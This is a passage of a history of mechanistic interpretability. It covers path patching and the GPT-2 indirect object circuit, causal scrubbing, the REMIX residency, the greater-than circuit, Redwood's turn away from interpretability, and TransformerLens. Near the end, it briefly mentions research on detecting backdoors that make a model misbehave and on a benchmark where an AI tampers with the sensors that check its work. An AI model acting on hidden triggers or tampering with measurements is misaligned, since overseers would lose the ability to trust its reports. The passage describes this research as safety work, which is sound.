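Ordinary activation patching could not have produced this map alone. Replacing a head's output also changes every later head that reads it, so a large effect may be direct or may pass through several other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. Each test sentence has a partner with the same wording but three unrelated names, which leaves no single right answer. The procedure has four steps:

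1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and hold every other head at its original output. The MLP layers recompute as usual.
3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver set to the saved value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

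The team worked backwards from the output, averaging each measurement over more than 200 sentence pairs. Patching the direct path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the final residual stream caused a large drop in the logit difference, while doing the same for head 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. The team called the first three heads name movers. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

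The team next patched paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the team called the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing back from their values led to two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and tracing back from the induction heads' keys led to the two previous-token heads. The team found three less clear-cut heads of these types through the S-inhibition heads' keys. It also ran the main early heads on random tokens, where they mostly behaved as their names suggest.

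*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised the technique into a formal method for stating and testing which paths through a model produce a behaviour.

The researchers found the backup name movers by accident. To check for other heads doing the same job, they removed all three name movers together, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with the largest effects that were not already in another group, using a 2% cut-off they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had trained the model to compensate, but they did not test this. Backup heads later became a separate research topic.

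### How well the circuit scored

The paper judges the circuit by three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name sentences built from the same template. The choice of sentences matters a great deal. An early version averaged over the task's own sentences, and those averages still carried the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. As a result, removing the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to do little harm.

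Faithfulness is the gap in logit difference between the full model M and the circuit C, |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. For any set of heads K in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and a researcher finds only one, the circuit is faithful but incomplete, because removing that copy disables the circuit while the full model can still use the other. The 26-head circuit did well when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. The team then searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap most. The worst set gave a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the full model's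 logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one setting. Head 8.10 easily meets this requirement, because removing it after the other three S-inhibition heads lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing any one of the weakest backup heads changes it by only about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

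The team also tried a smaller circuit with no negative or backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, even though it left out heads that the model uses. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups of them showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found gaps of similar size in both circuits.

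Wang and colleagues then used the circuit to design sentences that would confuse the model. Because the circuit detects repeated names, they predicted that repeating the correct name would cause errors. They added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary lowered the rate to 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough by itself to cause the errors. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their analysis did not cover.

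The account also leaves the MLP layers almost unexplained, because the team never removed them when it ran the circuit alone. Removing every MLP layer after the first changed the logit difference to −1.1, and removing only the first also made it negative. The team looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found a similarly small set of heads acting directly on the logits, but some of them attended to neither name.

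ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Interpretability in the Wild* for 2023, though its programme chairs asked for a more critical discussion of the limits and for changes to overstated claims. The conference's version of the abstract lists 28 heads instead of 26. The circuit has since become a standard example. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads that feed them, but credits the work to Anthropic. It is hard to test whether an AI system could find the circuit itself if it can already recite the answer.

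### A hypothesis as a second graph

By late 2022 each interpretability paper had its own set of checks, and readers had to understand the whole analysis to judge those checks. *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed deriving the test mechanically from the explanation. Its eight authors had been strongly influenced by the work on the indirect object circuit. One of them, Lawrence Chan, also worked on the modular-addition paper.

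A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts. The first is a graph of the model's computation, whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges show which outputs feed which inputs. The second is a simpler graph that a person can follow. The third is a mapping from each node of the simpler graph to a node of the model's graph. If an edge connects two nodes in the simpler graph, an edge must also connect the matching nodes in the model's graph. The mapping specifies what information a component carries, such as "whether the first number is above 3", but not how it encodes that information.

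Researchers may rewrite the model's graph in any way that leaves its outputs the same. For example, they can split a head's output into two terms and claim that only one matters.

The procedure then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. It goes as follows:

1. Pick an input at random from the dataset. Its label will serve to mark the final answer.
2. Start at the model's output and look at each component that feeds it.
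3. If the hypothesis includes the component, pick another input at random from those that give the same value at the matching node of the simple graph. Use that input for this component.
4. If the hypothesis leaves the component out, take its value from any random input. All the omitted components that feed the same node share one random input.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for whatever feeds each included component, treating its newly chosen input as the reference, until every path reaches the model's input.
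6. Calculate the output from these mixed values and measure the loss against the original label. Repeat many times and average.

Because the procedure follows each path separately, one head can receive values from several inputs at once, and a single run may combine dozens.

The method replaces the values it removes with values from other inputs instead of zeros or averages. In an earlier write-up, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argued that calling a component irrelevant usually means that it carries no useful information about the particular input, not that the model would run equally well without it. In their example, a model trained with dropout has a backup component that takes over when the main one is set to zero, which makes the main one look useless. Giving the main component a realistic but wrong value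 does not trigger the backup, so the model's performance drops.

### The score, with a small example

Redwood summarised the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

score = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the model's ordinary loss and L_scrubbed is its loss after all the replacements. L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are shuffled among the inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one with no connection to the model scores about zero. Scores can fall below zero or exceed 100%, so the metric is not a true fraction.

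This example simplifies one from the paper and uses invented numbers. A model reads two numbers and answers "yes" if either is above 3. Part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the output combines the two results. The dataset has four equally common inputs. The loss is 0.10 for a right answer and 2.10 for a wrong one.

One researcher proposes that both checks matter. Another proposes that only the first does.

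| Input | Right answer | Chance of error if both checks matter | Chance of error if only the first matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (8, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 7) | yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1) | no | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average loss | | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Score | | 100% | 33% |

Under the second proposal, for the input (1, 7), part A can take its value from (1, 7) or (2, 1), since the first number is 3 or less in both. Part B supposedly does not matter, so it can take its value from any of the four inputs. Two of them have a second number above 3, so the model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half.

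Shuffling matches a "yes" with a "no" 37.5% of the time, so L_random is 0.85. The second proposal therefore scores (0.85 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 33%. The first scores 100%, because every replacement it allows leaves the answer unchanged.

### Testing a bracket checker

Redwood first tried causal scrubbing on a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". In earlier, unpublished work, the team concluded that the model makes two checks. The first is whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds. The second is whether opening brackets ever outnumber closing ones when the string is read from the right. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 seemed to handle the first check and head 2.1 the second.

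The team tested successive versions of this explanation on random strings, on which the model was 99.99% accurate:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare only the numbers of brackets; head 2.1 makes the second check | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first bracket | 93% |
| The 93% version, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 88% |
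| The 93% version, plus how head 2.1 combines evidence from each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate formula for what head 0.0 measures | 84% |
| Both detailed accounts together | 72% |

Adding the check on the first bracket raised the score because it corrected a mistake. Adding detail usually lowered the score, because a more specific claim allows more replacements and any error in it lowers the score more. The hypothesis described the broad division of labour well. Its account of how the heads obtain their information was less accurate, particularly for head 2.1, where a misleading value at a single position can make the model classify a balanced string as unbalanced.

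### Testing induction heads

The second test used a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The team measured loss only where the current token was on a list of tokens chosen because induction often helps predict what follows them.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* starts from the textbook mechanism. An induction head's query and value come straight from the token embeddings, and its key comes from a previous-token head in the first layer. The researchers scored the claims about queries, keys and values separately and then together:

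| Version | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add information that every first-layer head carries, on average, from the current token and, for keys, the previous one | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
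| 4. Use version 2, but for queries treat those three heads as if they always attended to the current token itself | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Redwood preferred version 4 to version 3 despite its lower score, because it is more specific about what the three heads do. The refinements also show that, unlike in the textbook account, these induction heads look for matches over several tokens and use the output of most first-layer heads, not only the previous-token head. Some of the researchers behind the original induction-head paper had guessed a figure close to 35% before seeing it, so they already knew the textbook account was incomplete. The test measured the gap and showed which parts of the account needed correcting.

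Variengien then tested the name circuit, leaving the MLP layers free to act, as the paper had. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, or 22% when he also restricted what fed the circuit's heads. Both results varied widely between sentences. He gave two reasons why they were lower than the paper's 87%. Replacing activations with values from other sentences disrupts the model more than replacing them with averages, and causal scrubbing tests individual paths, whereas the paper's method let each head in the circuit pass its output along any path to the others. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, though not bad enough to "strongly question" the paper's claims. The 87% and 50% figures describe the same circuit in the same model, so neither is very informative without the method used to obtain it.

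### What the score can and cannot establish

A low score shows that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, because at least one replacement that should have been harmless under the hypothesis was not. A high score does not establish that the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis that every component matters, along with all the information in each one, permits no replacements and so scores 100% without explaining anything.

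Errors can also go unnoticed when the dataset has no input that would reveal them. If the model in the small example checked for numbers above 4, the claim that it checks for numbers above 3 would still score 100%, because none of the four inputs contains a 4. The bracket test had a milder version of this problem. The first hypothesis overlooked the check on the opening bracket but still scored 88%, and that score alone did not reveal the mistake. If only one input has a given property, the method has no matching input to swap it with and cannot test that part of the claim.

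In the bracket study, the team split the information reaching head 2.1 into separate terms, which should have made the test stricter, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. It rose because taking the terms from different strings diluted misleading signals that would otherwise have caused errors. To address this, Redwood proposed letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific, or require some values to come from the same input, in whatever way changes the result most.

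The baseline affects the score just as much. The bracket checker is very confident, so shuffling its answers produces a loss of 4.30. A model that ignored the brackets and always gave the correct overall odds, a 26% chance of balance, would have a loss of only 0.573. The final bracket hypothesis scored 72% but left a loss of 1.22, more than twice that of the constant guess. Measured against the constant guess, it would score about −113%, and the best hypothesis would fall from 93% to roughly half. After publication, Redwood acknowledged that it should have included this comparison, but defended the shuffled baseline because the aim is to explain the model's guesses, including how confident they are, and a constant guess explains none of that. The induction scores use yet another baseline, the loss when only the induction heads receive the wrong text. That raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213,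 so a score of 35% there refers to about a third of a small gap and can't be used to compare the explanation with the one for brackets.

The method is also slow, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. In a comment on *Causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris defended the elaborate procedure by saying he saw no other way to get one number for a whole explanation. Redwood made the method part of its residency that winter, but within a few months Shlegeris was unsure what the numbers meant.

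### The Stanford work that Redwood did not cite

Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others at Stanford had been publishing a closely related method, causal abstraction, since 2020. It also compares a neural network with a simpler model of its reasoning. In its basic operation, the interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces an internal value with the value from a second input. The researcher then makes the matching replacement in the simpler model and checks whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements for which they do.

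In the small example, a researcher could run the model on (2, 1) and copy in part A's value from (5, 6). The simple model predicts that the answer will change from "no" to "yes". Causal scrubbing never makes this replacement, because it only makes replacements that should leave every value in the hypothesis unchanged.

Redwood's posts did not mention this research. A commenter on the forum complained that safety researchers did not seem to engage with it and asked whether they were duplicating effort. A member of the Redwood team replied that they had known the Stanford papers well before writing, considered their own method "importantly different", and had forgotten to cite them. The claim to have known the papers is credible, since Wang and colleagues had cited one of them in November. The omission was still serious because the post presented a general method. Chan and colleagues had also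 left the Stanford papers out of the related-work section of their earlier write-up.

Readers disagreed about how new causal scrubbing was. One judged its differences from the Stanford method to be variations on the same basic idea. Another pointed out that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed most of those differences, for instance by allowing several replacements at once. The first reader then helped write *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions*, which found that each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing is more lenient because it never tests replacements that should change the answer, and because it compares average results, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. It is stricter because it follows each path separately, which lets it mix more inputs than the Stanford method can. Both methods check only the final output,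 so either can accept an explanation that includes an invented mechanism, as long as that mechanism never affects the answer.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes both Redwood techniques within the Stanford framework. It treats path patching as a series of interchange interventions, each building on the results of the last, and causal scrubbing as one of several ways to test a circuit by ablation.

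## The REMIX residency and why Redwood left interpretability

In late October 2022, Redwood invited applications for a paid research residency in Berkeley called the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, or REMIX. A few days later, it published the indirect object circuit. REMIX would bring in 30 to 50 people over the winter to look for more circuits of the same kind. Redwood's leaders were already losing confidence in the approach when the programme began, and by the following spring the organisation was leaving interpretability.

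### The plan

Under the terms in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022), participants would come for at least a month, mostly in December or January. Redwood would pay for their housing, travel and time. They needed Python, linear algebra and some experience with numerical or machine-learning software, but no background in interpretability. Anyone who didn't know how a transformer works would first build one using preparatory materials. Redwood particularly wanted people who had done experimental science in any field, because most of the work would be designing experiments on a model and interpreting the results.

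The first week was a training course:

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use Redwood's software to read the outputs of attention heads and intervene on a model |
| Tuesday | Replicate results about induction heads in a small language model |
| Wednesday | Apply causal scrubbing to induction heads in the same model |
| Thursday | Replicate some of the causal scrubbing results on the bracket checker |
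| Friday | Replicate some of the indirect object results |

After that, participants would split into small groups, each trying to explain how a model, probably GPT-2 small, produces some behaviour. They would also present their findings and criticise each other's. Redwood's staff would direct the research by default, so participants didn't need to bring their own projects. Participants could explore with any technique they liked, but they had to test serious results with causal scrubbing before submitting them for internal review.

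Redwood thought this requirement would let many people work in parallel. Someone had to judge the circuits they found, and the field had no agreed standard of evidence, so Redwood had expected a large group's results to be unreliable. With causal scrubbing, reviewers would not have to invent new checks for every project. Nadeau and colleagues acknowledged that the method can only reject explanations, but expected it to make reviewing far more efficient.

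Researchers might also use a larger collection of explanations to study questions that one circuit could not answer, such as whether different language models perform the same behaviour in similar ways. Shlegeris thought the research would probably be worth the programme's cost, but he saw strong reasons to doubt this estimate. The decision therefore rested partly on the value of training people and learning to run a large project. Redwood Research also hoped to hire some of the participants.

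### The bootcamp behind it

The training week copied the pair programming and prepared curriculum of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood had first run in December 2021. About 40 people came to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive machine learning. In a podcast with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, which Redwood published several years later, Shlegeris traced MLAB to a commercial coding bootcamp where he had learned web development at 19, among people desperate to change careers. He liked the intensity and found that beginners could work for hours at a stretch when someone nearby could help them as soon as they got stuck.

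Participants in MLAB's second round rated their likelihood of recommending it 9.2 out of 10 on average. Shlegeris later estimated that many MLAB participants, perhaps most, had gone on to work in AI safety. He added that a lot of them would have done so anyway, since the bootcamp mainly aimed to help people who were already interested. Some firmer evidence that Redwood's training helped people find jobs comes from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In spring 2023, it had three employees and two people on work trials whom it had found through Redwood's programmes and recruitment, more than from any other source.

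### Who came and what they produced

Redwood planned for 30 to 50 participants, and a reliable count of those who attended is hard to find. Critics of Redwood gave the same range in March 2023, but they may have taken it from the announcement. They also reported, from private conversations, that many of the projects had failed for lack of mentoring. At least one participant was delighted, and wrote that the month had shown how life could be "an order of magnitude better".

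The clearest research result from REMIX is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), a study of how GPT-2 small handles dates. According to the paper, Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Ollie Liu of the University of Southern California did their work as part of REMIX. Variengien, one of the researchers who identified the indirect object circuit, supervised them during an internship at Redwood. The three credit REMIX with many of the paper's ideas, techniques and collaborations, and thank Redwood for paying for computing and travel afterwards.

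### How GPT-2 small compares two years

A model given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences like this using 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". They left out years that GPT-2's tokeniser treats as a single token, such as 1700, because the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text.

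Their main measure was the total probability of the later years minus that of the start year and all earlier years. In the example, this is the probability of 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32. The result can range from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. A model that always answered 99 would score well without comparing anything, so the team also compared the years just before and just after the start year. The year after got 6 percentage points more probability than the year before.

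To find the circuit, they used path patching, with a second set of sentences in which the start year always ended in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will then raise it for every year after 01, including many wrong answers. They traced the behaviour back from the logits to the last four MLP layers and seven attention heads. The heads attend to the start year and move information about it to the end of the sentence, where the MLP layers raise the probability of later years.

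The team then ran the whole model with 01 sentences everywhere except along the paths in the circuit. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of its normal value. When they gave the 01 sentences only to the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to the wrong years. This is good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. Redwood had planned to require a causal scrubbing score from participants, but these experiments did not provide one.

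The next experiment separated each MLP layer's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later MLP layers. Layers are again numbered from zero, so layer 11 is the last:

| MLP layer | Fall in performance, direct path patched | Fall in performance, paths through later MLPs patched | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | Mostly supplies information to the later layers |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Raises years after the start year |
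| 10 | 56% | 16% | Raises years after the start year |
| 11 | not given | no later layers | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year |

The study examined the MLP layers in more detail than the work on indirect objects, which had left them almost unexplained. Patching any one of most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 had almost no effect. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the logits and can only make that pattern stronger or weaker, but the right pattern changes with the start year, so no single neuron could do the comparison. The contributions of the ten most important neurons added up to a rough version of "greater than".

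How the neurons come to respond to the right years is still unclear. The vectors entering the MLP layers were arranged in order of start year, but performance hardly changed when Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions that carried this order. A stronger method, which removed all the information about the year that a linear formula could extract from the heads' output, only lowered the probability difference to 64.7%. The ordering may therefore be largely incidental.

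The circuit also worked on some other prompts, recovering 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when the team added one MLP layer and two heads. GPT-2 small also used the circuit on prompts where it gave the wrong answer. If a war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still predicted a number above 32. The model could not complete "1732 is smaller than 17" and repeated 32 instead. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorising answers and understanding numbers.

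Later researchers have used the circuit to test new methods. For example, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tries to recover the circuit with a newer technique for tracing computations through a model, because earlier work had already described the circuit well.

### The streetlight objection

Hanna and colleagues had devised a task simple enough for a small model, and Wang's team had compared its own choice of task to searching under a streetlight, where it is easiest to look. Shlegeris called such work "streetlight interpretability". The objection was already in the REMIX announcement, as his main concern about the research applicants were signing up to do.

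He argued that Redwood had chosen its behaviours because they looked easy to explain, so explaining them revealed little about the rest of a language model. He suspected that models mostly predict text with "huge piles of correlations and heuristics", and that tidy algorithms like the one for indirect objects were exceptions. If so, it was unclear what an explanation of most behaviours would look like. He still supported the programme because he had learned something from each new example, though he thought this might well slow down after about ten more.

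Others made a similar complaint. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* discusses a network trained to label points. An attempt to reverse-engineer it produced no neat procedure, but it did produce a strong argument that looking for one was impractical, because the network seemed to label each point by interpolating from its neighbours. Cherry-picked successes such as the modular-addition network could mislead people into thinking all networks contain tidy programs. The greater-than circuit lends some support to this objection, even though it was a success. The researchers found the parts that mattered on a hand-picked task but couldn't explain how the neurons did the comparison.

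### "Is" or "was"

Shlegeris based his suspicion partly on a study by Greenblatt, most of which Redwood never published. Greenblatt wanted to know how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked the question because that choice accounts for a relatively large part of the models' prediction error, not because the answer looked simple.

He worked with models of two to four layers and rewrote their calculations as a sum. The first-order terms gave the effect of each earlier word individually, the second-order terms gave the effect of pairs of words, and so on. He then tried to understand each term, and to simplify it or set it to zero where he could, which involved reading an enormous amount of web text. The higher-order calculations took a great deal of compute, and he made the most progress on models he had built specially with an architecture that was easier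 to expand.

He found a huge number of small effects instead of an algorithm. For instance, an attention head might give a word more weight if it began with a capital letter, and another term would subtract part of that effect. He called this "a huge mess" and saw no way to reproduce the model's choices except by training another model.

Nobody outside Redwood can check this work, and Greenblatt has forgotten some of the details. He also thinks his method may have divided the models up in the wrong way and so caused some of the mess. But the REMIX announcement reported the same result in 2022, so he and Shlegeris did not make it up later to justify leaving. The work is also one of the few attempts from this period to explain a behaviour that researchers had not chosen for its simplicity.

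More generally, Greenblatt thought researchers studying circuits too rarely reported how much of the behaviour their mechanism explained. A researcher who changes a component and sees the expected effect has found one way the model does the task, but reports it as how the model does the task. Many smaller mechanisms may together matter more.

### Doubts during the holiday break

Causal scrubbing was supposed to measure that share. When Redwood applied it to explanations that people in the field had accepted, the numbers were, in Shlegeris's word, "unimpressive". The textbook account of induction heads, for example, had scored 35%. The scores depend heavily on the baseline, so they alone would be a weak reason to give up a field, but Greenblatt's study supported the same conclusion without using causal scrubbing.

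REMIX paused for a week over the holidays in December 2022. Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense. Greenblatt recalls that they were both already much more pessimistic before the programme started. He felt that the published papers had overstated the field's understanding, though he acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have read them carelessly.

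They also tried to list the safety problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model. Even for these, the best first project usually did not involve an explanation that a person could follow. A simpler use of the model's internals, such as training a classifier on them, might be enough.

Redwood's next projects, in early 2023, supported this view. In one, Redwood tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, while the model was running. The team began with elaborate methods inspired partly by causal scrubbing, and took too long to notice that simple baselines did better. Simple methods also did better on a benchmark for measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the sensors people use to check its work. Neither project directly tested circuit analysis, but both led Redwood to insist on comparing any complicated method with the best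 simple one, which few circuit papers had done. Redwood then turned to AI control, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy.

Shlegeris later said that what Redwood should have done "is not do interpretability, basically". He had chosen the field partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, but came to think that this skill mattered little there. He would have preferred to spend the time working out what an AI safety plan should contain. Greenblatt was less sure what they should have done, and attributed many of the failures to their inexperience as researchers. They had spent months building methods and infrastructure when they could have run small, quick experiments. Because some of the problems were specific to Redwood, its departure is weaker evidence against interpretability as a field.

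Shlegeris and Greenblatt's deeper doubt was whether networks have parts worth naming. Biologists can talk about proteins because the atoms in a protein are attached to one another and interact with each other far more than with anything else. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspected that networks have nothing comparable, in which case any description in terms of parts larger than the basic matrix operations would leave out a great deal.

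### The critique of March 2023

An anonymous group published a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of March 2023, much of it about the organisation's funding, management and working culture. Redwood had received just over $21 million, about a third of it to run a shared office for other groups, and the critics thought its output was small for the money. They considered the indirect object paper Redwood's best published research, but no more impressive than the modular-addition paper, which was mainly the work of two independent researchers. Nanda, one of the two, called the comparison unfair.

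REMIX was one of the critics' main examples of growing too fast. Redwood had brought in dozens of junior people to apply its methods, with too few experienced researchers to guide them, and it expected to drop the line of work within about six months. The critics asked how the programme could have been worthwhile even if it had gone well. If their account of the mentoring is right, the shared test had not solved the problem Redwood hoped it would. Beginners can use a test to reject a bad explanation, but not to decide which behaviour to study or when to abandon a project.

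Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed with much of this. He said Redwood's most important error was trying to grow too quickly, and that two people at its main funder had warned him about it several times. But he disagreed about which research mattered most, and considered causal scrubbing substantially more important than the indirect object paper. The critics accepted that causal scrubbing was more original, but were unsure it would lead to a practical way to judge explanations.

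What Shlegeris and Greenblatt said later helps explain Thomas's ranking. The circuit paper gave other researchers an example to copy, while causal scrubbing helped persuade Redwood that such explanations were much less complete than they looked.

### Why others carried on

Nanda knew most of this evidence and kept working on interpretability. He debated it with Greenblatt and Shlegeris in December 2023 in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue on LessWrong. The Redwood side estimated that replacing induction heads with code that only does induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of what those heads contribute. Nanda agreed that the heads also do other things. But he pointed out that models could have been entirely incomprehensible, and they clearly aren't, since heads that behave so much like induction heads appear in model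 after model. He also thought an explanation could be useful if it covered an important part of a behaviour, or just its gist.

Greenblatt wanted explanations that accounted for about 99% of a large model's performance. By his rough calculation, losing 2% would turn GPT-4 into GPT-3.5. GPT-2 small already achieves most of the improvement from a crude baseline to GPT-4, so an explanation could account for 90% of performance while describing only abilities that nobody worries about. Nanda found this "a compelling point" but did not accept the threshold. He thought the dangerous differences between two models were likely to be concentrated in a few places where the better one gets something right, and that a researcher could study those directly. He also suspected that the tests themselves caused some of the missing performance, because replacing a component's output gives the rest of the model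 inputs it never received in training.

His best example was head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that Wang's team could not explain. Three researchers in a mentorship programme had recently proposed that its general function is to stop the model from wrongly repeating earlier words. Their account covered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, though a more detailed version covered only 30 to 40%. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* the Redwood side replied that 30 to 40% is not a complete explanation, and that safety might require well over 99%.

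Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more modest case in the comments. When another reader urged the field to look for small sets of variables that determine a model's behaviour, Shah replied that people searching for circuits were already doing this, and that the main obstacle was the difficulty. He said they could not reach 99% on even one piece of behaviour while keeping the circuit small.

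The two sides disagreed less than their choices of work suggest. In its opening statement in the dialogue, the sceptical side still called mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some resources, and Shlegeris later said it might be worth doing for reasons other than his original ones. He thought temperament explained part of the difference. Redwood had set itself a goal, failed to reach it and kept saying so, whereas Nanda looked for projects likely to produce something good.

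Nanda's own hopes have since become more modest. In July 2025, while running the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team gave up the ambition to reverse-engineer whole models and began choosing problems where it could measure whether its methods helped, much as Redwood had tried in early 2023.

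## Free tools and small open models

REMIX participants used Redwood's own software and had staff nearby to help. Researchers working alone needed a free substitute, and TransformerLens became the usual one. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda explains that he wrote the library because he was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Good free software existed for running and training models, but very little for examining their internals. Nanda borrowed the library's main ideas from Anthropic's Garcon. Conmy and Variengien used an earlier version, called EasyTransformer, for the code that accompanied the indirect object paper.

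### Reading and changing a model's internal values

A user loads a model by name, such as "gpt2-small", with one line of code. The library puts a labelled hook point around every value the model computes, so the user's code can read the value or replace it before the calculation continues. For example, "blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern" labels the attention shares of every head in layer 0. Other labels cover the heads' queries, keys and values, the neurons, and the residual stream before and after each part of a layer. PyTorch's own hooks act on whole layers, which makes it awkward to change a single value inside one.

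Most experiments need only two commands. The first runs a text through the model and stores all the internal values under their labels. The second runs a text while applying a user-written function to the values at chosen hook points. In the notebook, Nanda uses the second command to set the value vectors of head 0.8 to zero, which raises GPT-2 small's loss on one sentence from 4.00 to 5.45. The command normally removes the function afterwards, but if the function crashes, it can stay attached and spoil later experiments.

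The notebook also runs activation patching on the indirect object task. Both texts begin "After John and Mary went to the store". The clean text continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right answer is "John". The corrupted text has "John gave" instead, which makes "Mary" the right answer. In outline, the experiment is:

```
diff(run) = logit for "John" - logit for "Mary"

clean   = run(clean_text), saving every internal value
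corrupt = run(corrupted_text)

for each layer:
    for each position:
        patched = run(corrupted_text), but with the residual stream
                  at this layer and position copied from clean
        share[layer, position] = (diff(patched) - diff(corrupt))
                                 / (diff(clean) - diff(corrupt))
```

The difference is 4.28 in the clean run and −2.74 in the corrupted run. The loop runs the model 204 times, once for each pairing of the 12 layers with the 17 tokens (including one the library adds at the start). In the early layers, only the second mention of a name matters, because it is the only token that differs between the two runs. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final "to". Wang's team had found the S-inhibition heads in the same two layers, so a beginner can locate part of their circuit with a short program.

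By default, the library also rewrites a model's weights in a simpler form that gives the same predictions. The rewritten weights show a fixed bias that GPT-2 small adds to each token's logit, regardless of the text. This bias is about 1.3 higher for "John" than for "Mary". Nanda estimates that the difference is roughly a third of the indirect object circuit's effect. If "John" were always the right answer in an experiment, the measured effect of the circuit would include this difference.

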